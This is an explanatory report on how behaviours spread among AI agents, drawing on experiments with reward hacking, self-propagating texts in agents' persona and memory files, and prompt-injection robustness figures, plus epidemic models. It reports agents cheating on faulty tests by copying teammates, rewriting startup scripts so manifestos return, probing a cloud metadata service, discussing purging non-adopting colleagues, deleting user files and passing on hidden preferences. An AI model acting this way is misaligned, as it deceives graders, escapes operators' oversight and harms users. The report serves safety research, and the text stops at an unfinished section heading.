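# How behaviours spread through populations of AI systems, and what individual robustness does and does not prevent

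## What does it mean for a behaviour to spread between AI systems?

A behaviour spreads between AI systems when one system takes it up because of something another system wrote or did. These systems are mostly *agents*, language models that work in repeated steps with little human direction, using tools to read files, run code and send messages. Companies increasingly run agents in groups whose members read one another's messages, files and finished work. Agents whose outputs can become one another's inputs, by design or by accident, form a *population*. Safety tests have mostly examined one agent at a time, so it is unclear how far a good result carries over to the population.

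### How one agent's output reaches another

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. While an agent works, its weights stay the same, but its *context*, the text available to it when it acts, changes. The context begins with a system prompt, in which the developer or operator sets out the agent's role and rules. The user's request follows, and then whatever the agent reads or writes. A context has limited room and usually ends with the session, so many agents also keep a memory file that they can read after a reset.

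*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated coding team of six agents that took tasks from a common queue, worked in one shared set of files, sent one another private messages and kept notes in a file named MEMORY.md. A belief that an agent wrote there could outlast the context in which the agent picked it up.

A behaviour can spread between agents that never exchange messages. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) put coding agents into teams with a shared record of submitted work. When one agent submits code, the record lists it as "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. In the next round, a second agent opens the record before submitting its own solution, which puts the first agent's code in the second agent's context.

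One of the tests in this experiment was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could report the fault or use a trick to pass the test, which its instructions forbade. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated this way. In the teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

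### The usual measure of one agent's robustness

*Individual robustness* is how well one agent, tested alone, resists attempts to change its behaviour. Testers mostly measure it with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads during a task, such as an email it has to summarise. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction as if the user had given it. The standard statistic is the attack success rate, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines as the fraction of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's target action. Since real attackers can try again, many testers also report the share of cases in which at least one of several attempts works.

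An attacker's success rate over many attempts can be much higher than the rate for a single attempt. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety documentation for that model, Anthropic put the chance of a successful injection at 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported 3.1% and 20.0%. If every attempt on Sol had the same independent chance of success, $p = 0.031$, then 15 attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^{15}$, or about 38%. The observed 20.0% is much lower, which suggests that the weaknesses are concentrated in particular scenarios. A coding test in the same document also suggests this. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on. Only 0.56% of its attempts succeeded, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.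 Anthropic notes that this attacker had practised on the same scenarios, an advantage that real attackers usually lack.

The tester's effort affects the measured success rate of attacks even more. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) first tested seven agents with a fixed set of injections, which succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. It then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the injections in response to what the agent did, and the success rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The agents' ranking also changed, with Kimi K2 going from one of the lowest rates (0.59%) to the highest.

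The choice of target has a similar effect. Most tests check for one prescribed harmful action. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) also counted injections aimed at an incorrect outcome close to the user's task. On AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, the single-attempt success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.8% for the prescribed actions and 13.7% for these incorrect outcomes.

Even the robustness ranking of three models from the same family can change from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Luna was the most robust of its family, at 2.94%, and Sol the least, at 3.77%. In the benchmark that Anthropic used, Luna was the least robust, at 43.9% within 15 attempts. The methods differ, so neither ranking refutes the other, but a single number clearly can't describe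 Luna's robustness.

The measure is still useful because it separates models that differ widely. In a tracker from the security firm Gray Swan, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Human attackers also find differences between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Developers can also train against the measure directly. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to find weaknesses before release, because its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests.

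All of these figures, however, come from one agent facing an attacker. They contain no second agent that might pick the behaviour up.

### Starting, adopting, exposing, recovering

Suppose an agent cheats on 1% of its tasks when tested alone. This figure measures how often the agent starts cheating spontaneously. It does not measure how the agent responds when another agent's cheating appears in its context, or how many other agents will read its work. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from epidemiology to distinguish such quantities.

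The first agent to show a behaviour is the *seed*, whether the behaviour arose by itself or an experimenter planted it. A seed is more likely in a larger population. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of starting the behaviour, 10,000 independent decisions have about a 63% chance of producing at least one seed. Real decisions are less independent, since agents often share a prompt or model version and may fail together. Small changes in the instructions can also change the rate. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a single sentence, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents who received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who did not receive it.

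The *adoption probability*, *q*, is the chance that an agent exposed to a behaviour takes it up. Wu and colleagues tested it in 20 scenarios with three versions each. The agent received a legitimate task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or an unfinished history in which the prohibited step came next, followed only by the message "Continue". Across the four model services in the main comparison, agents carried out the prohibited action in 0–5% of the legitimate tasks and 40–95% of the unfinished histories. Harm was also 5 to 45 percentage points more frequent with unfinished histories than with direct requests. An agent that refuses a direct request may therefore still carry out the same action when it looks like work in progress.

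The experiment ran each service through each version of a scenario once, so 5% is one case out of 20. The researchers generated the unsafe histories with a model they had modified to refuse less, and presented them to the recipient as its own earlier work, which is a stronger form of exposure than a note from an unknown source. The experiment covers only one *hop*, a single transmission to a new adopter, so it shows high susceptibility but does not show a chain of transmissions.

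An agent that currently holds a behaviour and could pass it on is a *carrier*. Its *reach*, or *d*, is the expected number of other agents it exposes while it holds the behaviour. Reach depends largely on the deployment, particularly on which agents read each other's files and whether the barriers between agents actually work. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate software containers with the default settings of a public coding-agent tool and found that one could read fresh data from the other over the network. Testing the model alone would never reveal this. Together with adoption, reach determines the reproduction number, which is the average number of new adopters per carrier.

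*Recovery* is a carrier's return to normal behaviour, by its own correction or through an outside reset. The longer it takes, the more agents the carrier can expose. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A new context removed most of the effect in that case, but it may do less when the next session loads a memory file that contains the behaviour. Recovery is easy to overcount because an agent that does no harm in a test may have timed out or tried to do harm and failed.

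### Persuasion, imitation and conformity

A behaviour can spread because someone wants it to. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave one agent in a coding team a system prompt with an ideology and a drive to spread it, but let it act only by sending messages. In one run, the agents drifted from their programming task to whales, founded a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their memory files. In this kind of spread, one agent persuades others, who then persuade more. Self-copying text belongs in the same category even when it involves little persuasion, for instance when a shared memory stores an incoming message word for word and returns it to every agent that looks something up. Both are manipulation in the ordinary sense, and of the ways behaviours spread, they are the ones prompt-injection tests come closest to covering. Somewhat reassuringly, the same study found that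 harmful ideologies spread less readily than benign ones, and that a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune.

Behaviour can also spread by imitation, without any agent promoting it. The agents in Vaid's teams copied what they saw in a record of finished work that had passed. They cheated no more often when the cheating agent also posted a chat message in favour of its cheat. With the message, 53 of 84 teammates cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it. An agent trained to distrust instructions from strangers has no obvious reason to distrust a colleague's approved code, and in most teams doing so would make it a worse colleague.

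In convergence through *conformity*, an agent leans towards what most of the others it sees have chosen, and the group can reach an outcome that no member picked. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game in random pairs. Each player chose one of ten letters, and both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they did not. The agents remembered only their last five encounters, and their prompts did not mention a wider population, but every population still settled on a single letter. Some letters won more often than others, including in populations of Llama-2-70b-Chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents had shown no detectable preference in their first choice. These are old models and the game rewarded agreement, but the result is a clear example of a group bias that testing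 each member at the outset would have missed.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how an agent's likelihood of adopting a claim changes as more of its peers endorse it. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, staying low up to a threshold, then climbing steeply and levelling off. The threshold depends on how plausible the claim is, how reliable its source is and the agent's disposition. In Vaid's experiments on imitation of accepted work, by contrast, a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it only to 94%. A value of *q* measured with one peer in view could therefore be about right for copied code but far too low for a belief that half the group already holds.

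Where agents imitate or conform, nobody need send a malicious instruction, and an attack success rate has no attack to count.

### Where the concern came from

The current framing owes much to Hammond, Chan and colleagues' 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They objected that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact. They argued that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm across a network. They also pointed out that adversarial testers usually assume a malicious human user before release, and so overlook what other agents might do. Even capable agents that each serve their own principals faithfully, they added, can produce disastrous results together.

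One of their own small experiments shows how this can happen without an attacker. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, each time in a new style, and after each rewrite the researchers checked how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though any single rewrite might have passed as a tolerable paraphrase.

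Much of the 2025 case relied on analogies with power-grid blackouts and stock-market crashes, since populations of advanced agents were, by its own account, still rare. Researchers have since run a number of experiments with groups of agents. Coordination has also been seen outside the laboratory, in the July 2026 intrusion into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board. Meanwhile, developers have put most of their measurable effort into making each model harder to manipulate. It is still unclear whether that is enough to predict how a behaviour will spread through a population, or to stop it.

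## How does a behaviour pass from one agent to the next?

A behaviour passes from one agent to another in several steps, and a test of a single agent's resistance covers only one of them. First, a carrier exposes another agent to the behaviour through a message, a file or finished work. The recipient reads this material and adopts the behaviour. If its context is about to end, the recipient also needs to store the behaviour somewhere its next session will load. The chain continues only if the recipient then exposes another agent.

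Papadopoulos and colleagues published a transcript that shows all of these steps. An agent named Coral started with an empty context and found in its files a one-line advertisement for a cryptocurrency and instructions for preserving the line and offering it to other agents. Coral told a second agent, Quake, about them. Quake asked for the full instructions, warned that it would refuse anything deceptive, and then copied the text into the file that describes its character. The software loads that file at the start of each of Quake's later sessions, so Quake now carried the text too.

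Transmission can fail at any step. A carrier may forget to mention the behaviour, especially if it starts a session with unfinished work. A recipient may refuse, or it may comply once and tell nobody, which causes harm but no further spread. An agent that saves the behaviour in a file it never reopens has effectively recovered at the next reset.

Some kinds of spread need fewer steps. In Vaid's teams, submitting work to the shared record was already exposure.

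The form in which a behaviour arrives also affects whether the recipient adopts it. Wu and colleagues shortened the unfinished histories from their experiment to roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of the earlier agent's output, then told the recipient to continue. DeepSeek V4 Flash had carried out the prohibited action in 85% of cases with the complete history, but did so in none of the 60 shortened ones. This is not evidence of resistance, because its agents timed out or left the task unresolved every time. GLM-5.3 Flash carried out the action in six of 60 cases, all among the 22 histories that ended on a complete tool call, meaning a fully specified action waiting to run. The other 38 histories broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. A ready-made action may therefore influence a recipient more than a long argument for it. Wu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they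 did not vary the ending independently of the rest of the history.

### A team of six

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether a belief could take hold in their simulated coding team. Each of the six agents, including the seed, had 30 turns. After that, the five non-seed agents learned that their contexts were about to disappear and got one last turn to write down what mattered to them. A language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, clear advocacy of the belief itself, counted as adoption.

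That standard for conviction is strict, so it can miss agents that pass on a belief without adopting it. In the runs about whale welfare, an agent that only retold the seed's story and passed it along scored 1, which did not count as adopting the belief, even though the agent had exposed others to it.

The researchers tested two benign beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of AI over humans and the global dominance of a single country. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to the belief in AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Concern for AI welfare spread in all of these models except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents did not record it in memory, apparently because they lacked the skill.

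With Gemini 3 Flash, AI supremacy changed the agents' actions as well as their writing. In some trials they dropped their assigned work, put manifestos into shared files and edited a startup script so that the text would return. The most serious step, a network command aimed at the cloud provider's internal metadata service, occurred in one of 20 trials. More often, agents discussed how to isolate or "purge" colleagues that had not joined, and some of these conversations were between two agents that had started clean.

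In the basic layout, the seed could message all five colleagues directly, so much of the adoption took only one hop. In another layout, the seed could reach just one agent, which could in turn reach the rest. Adoption was low there because the belief usually failed to pass from that agent to the others. One persistent sender can therefore convert a whole team, and an observer can't infer from the team's adoption rate how far the belief would spread without that sender.

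### A chain of agents that forget

To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues gave each agent its own sandbox and let it meet one other agent at a time, with ten turns each. After every meeting, they wiped the agents' contexts but kept their files, and the agents that had adopted the behaviour then met clean ones. Each agent started with two files, both of which it could edit. MEMORY.md was a notebook that the agent could choose to open. SOUL.md described the agent's character and goals, and the software inserted its contents into the system prompt of every session. This setup imitates OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents, and recipients normally began with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md.

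A successful behaviour would soon have produced too many carriers to simulate, so the researchers fixed the number of meetings per hop and divided them among the current carriers. The share of meetings that produced a new carrier estimates $p$, the chance that a meeting at that hop transmits the behaviour. Roughly, the number of carriers should grow if each carrier meets more than $1/p$ other agents.

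Besides beliefs, the researchers tested four instructions for agents: create a file containing the cryptocurrency advertisement, tag every file they committed to a code repository, delete files from the user's home directory, and install software from an unknown source. After a small drop at the second hop, these instructions spread at a roughly constant rate. An automated search had selected the texts for their ability to spread, so the rates do not indicate how often an ordinary remark would spread.

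Agents sometimes became carriers, able to pass the instruction on, without following it themselves. This was clearest for the software installation, where some agents inspected the script before running it. Counting only the harm done would therefore miss some carriers.

### Who breaks the chain, sender or recipient?

Papadopoulos and colleagues also recorded why attempts failed. They counted a failure by the sender if the carrier never brought the behaviour up, and a failure by the recipient if the carrier did but the other agent, for instance, refused. The first three number columns below are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them.

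| Where the carrier held the behaviour | Success | Sender failed | Recipient failed | Chance of sending | Chance of adoption once sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, in SOUL.md | 61% | 1% | 38% | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Later carriers, in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Later carriers, in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% | 0.32 | 0.53 |

An attempt succeeds only if the carrier sends the behaviour and the recipient then adopts it:

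$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{send}) \times P(\text{adopt} \mid \text{sent})$$

Later carriers with the behaviour in SOUL.md sent it 77% of the time ($1 - 0.23 = 0.77$). Their overall success rate was 55%, so the chance of adoption once sent was about 71% ($0.55 / 0.77 \approx 0.71$). Carriers that kept it in other files sent it 32% of the time ($1 - 0.68 = 0.32$) and had an overall success rate of 17%, so the chance of adoption once sent was about 53% ($0.17 / 0.32 \approx 0.53$).

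Most of the difference comes from how often each group sent the behaviour. The first group succeeded about 3.2 times as often as the second, because it was 2.4 times as likely to send the behaviour and its recipients were 1.3 times as likely to adopt it. If the second group had sent the behaviour as often as the first, its success rate would have risen from 17% to about 41%, compared with about 23% if its recipients had been as receptive as the first group's.

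The transcripts suggest this happened because the system prompt didn't mention the behaviour when it sat outside SOUL.md. When the carrier started up, it missed or dismissed the instructions in its files and often didn't try to pass them on.

The agents themselves chose where to store the text, which weakens the comparison because those that kept it out of SOUL.md may have been less convinced to begin with. Only 12% of later carriers were in this group, and they sent the behaviour in about a third of their attempts, so the adoption figure of 0.53 also rests on a small part of the data.

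Even so, the split affects what a robustness test can predict. In the reproduction number, the chance of sending is part of reach, $d$, while the chance of adoption once sent is $q$. A test that shows one agent a hostile message measures something close to $q$, so here it would have detected only the smaller of the two differences.

The seed's row is consistent with this. Its SOUL.md contained only the text to be spread, and it almost always sent that text. Later carriers had usually merged the text with OpenClaw's default character and sent it less often, but their recipients were somewhat more likely to adopt it (0.71, against 0.62 for the seed's recipients). This may be a selection effect, since any version that reached a later hop had already been adopted by at least one agent.

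### What arrives after ten hops

A behaviour can keep spreading after its original content has largely gone. In the runs with beliefs, Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as a carrier if its files contained anything it was likely to pass on, whether or not it was the original belief. They then asked carriers questions designed to bring out the original belief. For example, they asked for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated agents to test for concern about AI welfare. Some beliefs faded from the answers over ten hops while the rate of transmission held steady.

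One message about the dominance of the American technological system became a note about the agents' dependence on Linux servers. Another lost its position on AI rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds that treat one another as real. The researchers found that messages changed because agents retold them in their own words, usually in a form that other agents would find easier to accept, and blended them with the helpful character in their default SOUL.md. The beliefs that lasted were mostly those that agents copied word for word.

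Beliefs also weakened when moved to a new setting. When the texts that had worked in the coding team were run in the chain, those for AI supremacy and German dominance did not reach the second agent. The whale texts disappeared within a few hops. The texts for the other three beliefs lasted all ten hops, but the agents carrying them showed only weak signs of the belief.

Drift can also make a behaviour more contagious. The researchers ran the four instructions through 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each, and kept only SOUL.md between sessions. All four were still spreading at the end. Two had hardly changed, because altered copies kept dying out. The advertisement and the software installation had accumulated changes, and when the researchers tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each, some spread better than the original. Nobody designed these improvements; they arose because only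 copies that an agent had adopted went on to the next hop. A robustness test that used the original text would have underestimated how likely agents were to adopt these versions.

### Which agents make good carriers

Resistance varied widely between models. In the chain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Even when the researchers made it the seed, it deleted the text from its SOUL.md and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but its resistance weakened when its SOUL.md was empty. More capable models were not reliably safer, and immunity to one behaviour may not extend to another. GPT-5.4 had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible to the four instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers had chosen partly because it was easy to influence.

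The finding that harmful content spreads less well also has exceptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted none of the openly harmful ideologies in the chain, but it adopted and passed on all four instructions, including the one to delete a user's files, when the text presented the action as useful. Another instruction, to leak secrets, failed in repeated attempts on Haiku but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. Resistance seems to depend on the agent recognising the harm, which is harder when an action looks like routine maintenance.

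Agents with an empty SOUL.md and no task were the most susceptible. A colourful personality did not reliably protect an agent. One agent playing a pirate installed the software and copied the instructions in character. Giving agents a coding task reduced spread, but mainly because carriers focused on their project files and did not pass the behaviour on. A test of the recipient alone would not detect this, because the failure is in sending.

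A carrier's tendency to send messages may also have a traceable cause inside the model. The texts that spread often used language about consciousness, persistence and resonance. In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, the researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with this language. When they amplified the pattern in an agent with a harmless enthusiasm, such as a love of books, the agent contacted others substantially more often. They caution that the texts they used to find the pattern may also have differed in how strongly they urged the reader to spread the message.

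### A warning that stopped the chain

The most effective defence in the study was a short paragraph at the end of SOUL.md. It told agents that self-spreading ideas existed and that they should refuse anything they were asked both to do and to pass on. In the chain, it stopped all four instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested more than 150 texts on Claude Haiku 4.5, looking for one that could get past the warning, but none spread beyond one hop. In rare cases, the recipient carried out the action but refused to pass it on. Often, the warned agent persuaded the carrier to clean up its own SOUL.md.

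The warning worked so well partly because all the successful texts explicitly asked the agent to pass them on, and the warning described that request. Without such a request, the chain died out. The researchers accept that a more sophisticated attack might persuade an agent to ignore its system prompt altogether. The warning also would not obviously help against imitation, which involves no request to pass anything on.

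### The simulated social network

Agents in the chain meet in pairs and have little else to do. To test a busier setting, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had six agents fill it with ordinary posts and comments. A clean agent then browsed the network, where the newest post contained the behaviour. If the agent stored the behaviour, the researchers wiped its context, advanced the network by two hours and let it browse again. To continue the chain, the agent had to write a new post that could persuade the next reader to adopt the behaviour.

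Some texts convinced the first agent to adopt a behaviour, including on Claude Haiku 4.5, but an extensive search found none that reached a second agent, even when the agents had an empty SOUL.md and the content was harmless. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and their attention was divided among other posts. Agents that adopted a behaviour also diluted it when they wrote about it. One that had picked up a simple welcome ritual for new members wrote an essay on the philosophy of arrival and mentioned the ritual only in passing.

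The researchers got further only when a conventional malicious script did the copying instead of the agent, overwriting SOUL.md as soon as the agent ran it. About 60% of attempts on Gemini 3 Flash then completed one hop, compared with about 5% on GPT-5.4, while the same text failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test a second hop.

The researchers' network was small, and nobody else posted while an agent was browsing. Returning carriers also recognised the same few names, which may have made a new post seem pointless. The researchers still expect spread to be harder on a real network, and they found no clear case of sustained spread between agents when they searched Moltbook itself.

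The experiments show that a text can pass through many agents under favourable conditions: an editable system prompt, idle recipients and long private conversations. They provide weaker evidence about busy agents with long histories, which the study barely explored. The texts were optimised for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the comparison may make other models look more resistant than they are.

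### Transmission without a visible message

In all these cases, someone reading the messages could have seen what was spreading. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a preference could pass between agents that never mentioned it. It built on research into subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference from seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model may associate a particular number with lions, so that a prompt about the number makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

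The main experiment placed six copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in a chain. The first agent's system prompt told it to favour a certain number, and a user message asked it to spread its enthusiasm. The other five had ordinary instructions. Each agent wrote to the next, and the researchers repeated the conversation 20 times for each number. They then gave each agent the messages it had sent or received and asked it 200 times for its favourite animal. They discarded the runs in which an agent had named the target animal, fewer than 1% of the total. As a control, they repeated the procedure with ten random numbers.

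With ten numbers chosen for their association with lions, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as the untouched model did. By the sixth agent, that ratio had fallen to 3.1. For the strongest number, it fell from about 1,386 to 9.4. Random numbers, used as a control, also raised the rate, but the chosen numbers had a significantly larger effect at every position in the chain.

These multiples make the effect sound larger than it was. No answer rate can exceed 100%, so an increase of 1,386 times implies that the untouched model named the lion at most 0.07% of the time. An average increase of 3.1 times then puts the sixth agent at about 0.22% or less, roughly one answer in 450. The preference crossed five hops but mostly disappeared along the way. If the loss had been even, each hop would have kept about 37% of the previous agent's rate. In the chain of forgetful agents, by contrast,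 agents often copied the written instructions exactly, and the transmission rate hardly fell.

The transmission was also only partly hidden. The agents discussed the number openly, and a monitor looking for an odd fixation could have noticed it. But the monitor could not have learned from the messages that the number was linked to lions. Because that link depends on the model, another model in a mixed population might repeat the number without acquiring the preference. Weckbecker and colleagues tested each agent with the conversation still in its context, so the experiment does not show whether the preference would persist after that context was cleared.

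A fondness for lions is harmless, and the researchers chose it because it is easy to measure. To test for a harmful effect, they also asked multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They report that a bias planted in one agent can make agents further along the chain less truthful, though in the abstract they write only that it "may degrade" truthfulness. If the effect holds in larger models, it would be a problem for any defence that searches messages for suspicious instructions, including the kind of warning that worked so well against written instructions.

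### Channels that nobody set up

Every transmission needs a channel, and some channels exist without the operator's knowledge. Developers often test many agents at once, each on its own task, and assume that the runs are separate. Wu and colleagues checked that assumption by auditing 14 deployments of public evaluation software, which covered agents for coding, web browsing, phone use and business tasks. They read the source code and documentation for all 14, but ran only five local probes to see whether data could actually cross a boundary. The evidence is therefore much stronger for some deployments than for others. These are the cases they considered most relevant:

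| Evaluation software | Basis | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Docker version | Probe | One container read data from another over the default network |
| Harbor, Docker version | Probe | A direct request from one container to another timed out |
| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | Probe | One attempt could overwrite another's files in a shared workspace |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | Probe | Two trials loaded independent copies of the data |
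| WebArena with BrowserGym and AgentLab | Source code only | Runs can share a web application and user accounts |
| Inspect, generated Docker templates | Source code only | The settings switch networking off |

In the first case, the receiving container held no copy of the data before the transfer. The two containers shared no folder, only the default network that Docker, the software that runs them, had assigned to both. When the researchers disabled networking in the receiving container, the transfer failed, but the container could still do its local work.

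Harbor also uses Docker but gives each project its own network, which blocked the same kind of request. Whether two runs can communicate therefore depends on how the software is deployed, so you can't tell from the benchmark's name alone.

The possibility of transfer in WebArena is inferred from source code, and the researchers did not demonstrate it. Separate browser windows can open the same application, so an agent could in principle leave a note there for another agent to find, even one that starts after the first has finished. The software's scheduling rules make such overlaps less likely. The finding for Inspect also comes from source code alone, but that code indicates that the channel is closed.

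The successful probe shows only that a path exists. The researchers gave the receiving container the sender's address, and no language model took part. For a behaviour to spread this way, an agent would still have to discover the path, have a reason to use it and reach a recipient that acts on what it finds. The audit did not test these steps. Still, an estimate of how far a behaviour can spread would miss such paths if it counted only the messages agents are meant to exchange.

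## How is spread through a population calculated?

Researchers use models from the study of infectious disease to calculate how far a behaviour will spread between agents. An epidemic model sorts people into groups, such as those who can still catch the disease and those who have it, and sets the rates at which they move between groups. It leaves out most of what happens inside any one patient, but a few such rates are enough to predict whether a single case will die out or start an epidemic.

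### From diseases to computer viruses

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied this method to computer viruses in 1991, and were among the first to do so, according to *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks*. They worked with homogeneous networks, in which every machine has equal contact with the others. The central result of such models is that a virus can spread widely if an infected machine infects, on average, more than one other before someone cleans it. Below that threshold, the virus dies out.

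In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), the IBM researchers then compared the theory with incidents in a large sample of PCs. They reported that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many fell below the threshold. Viruses also spread more slowly than exponential growth would predict, which the researchers explained by people exchanging software mostly within local circles. In *Computer Viruses* (1995), White, Kephart and Chess observed that technical accounts usually concentrated on the details of individual viruses, an approach they considered useful but limited.

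*Agent Smith* (2024) extended the approach to simulated populations of up to one million AI agents, which talked in random pairs. All of them ran LLaVA-1.5, an early model that reads both text and images. After the researchers put one manipulated image in one agent's memory, the number of agents carrying it grew exponentially, and almost all of them came to behave harmfully. The researchers also derived a condition under which a defence provably restrains the spread, but left open how to build a practical defence that meets it. The model is now obsolete, and few real agents are paired at random.

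### Four states of a session

Wu and colleagues apply the disease model to agent sessions, because two sessions of the same model can behave differently at the same moment. Each session is in one of four states:

- **Susceptible:** its context is clean.
- **Exposed:** it has received material that carries the behaviour, but has neither acted on it nor passed it on.
- **Infected:** it has taken up the behaviour and can act on it and expose others, which makes it a carrier.
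- **Recovered:** it has returned to normal or moderated its behaviour, or someone has quarantined or reset it.

A seed goes from susceptible to infected without any exposure. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, and a session can become susceptible again after someone resets it. The recovered group also includes both agents that corrected themselves and agents that an operator stopped, so its size alone doesn't show how well agents correct themselves.

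### The chance that a seed appears

Suppose each decision has a probability $p$ of starting the behaviour spontaneously. The chance that one decision does not start it is $1-p$, and the chance that $M$ independent decisions all avoid it is $(1-p)^M$. The chance of at least one seed is therefore

$$P(\text{seed}) = 1-(1-p)^M.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, 1,000 decisions give a 9.5% chance of a seed, 10,000 give the 63% mentioned earlier, and 50,000 give 99.3%.

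Small tests cannot measure a very low failure rate. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, three of the four services did no harm in 20 legitimate tasks each. Even if the tasks were all alike, that result would be compatible with a true rate of harm of up to 13.9% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 decisions without a failure.

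What happens after a seed appears depends on reach, adoption and recovery.

### From one carrier to the next

The reproduction number is $R = d \times q$, where $d$ is reach and $q$ is the adoption probability. Wu and colleagues break reach down further, into the rate at which a carrier exposes others, $\lambda$, and the rate at which carriers recover, $\gamma$:

$$d = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}.$$

An agent remains a carrier for an average time of $1/\gamma$. A carrier that exposes two agents an hour for four hours has a reach of 8. If each exposed agent has a 10% chance of adopting the behaviour, $R = 8 \times 0.10 = 0.8$.

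One seed then produces 0.8 new carriers on average. They produce 0.64, those produce 0.51, and so on. Including the seed, the expected size of the whole cascade is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R},$$

which is 5 agents when $R = 0.8$. The sum is finite only if $R$ is below 1.

| Reach (*d*) | Adoption probability (*q*) | *R* | Average cascade, including the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 5 agents |
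| 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.7 agents |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 | No finite average |
| 20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | No finite average |

Halving the adoption probability shrinks the average cascade from 5 agents to 1.7. But if carriers then go unnoticed for ten hours instead of four, reach rises to 20 and $R$ rises to 1 despite the lower adoption probability. Near the threshold, small increases in $R$ greatly enlarge the average cascade, which is 10 agents at $R = 0.9$ and 20 at $R = 0.95$.

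Outcomes vary widely around these averages. If a carrier exposes exactly eight agents, each with a 10% chance of adopting, there is a 43% chance that it converts none of them ($0.9^8$). Many seeds therefore convert no one, while a few long cascades pull the average up to 5. An $R$ above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain.

The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of agents without the behaviour. As the behaviour spreads through a finite population, a growing share of a carrier's contacts already have it. With random contacts, an $R$ that starts at 2 falls to 1 once half the population has adopted the behaviour.

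Wu and colleagues did not estimate $R$ for any deployment. They had no data on contact rates, recovery times or onward transmission. They write that researchers would need to record which session read which text, and what the session did next, to get these data.

### Populations with more than one model

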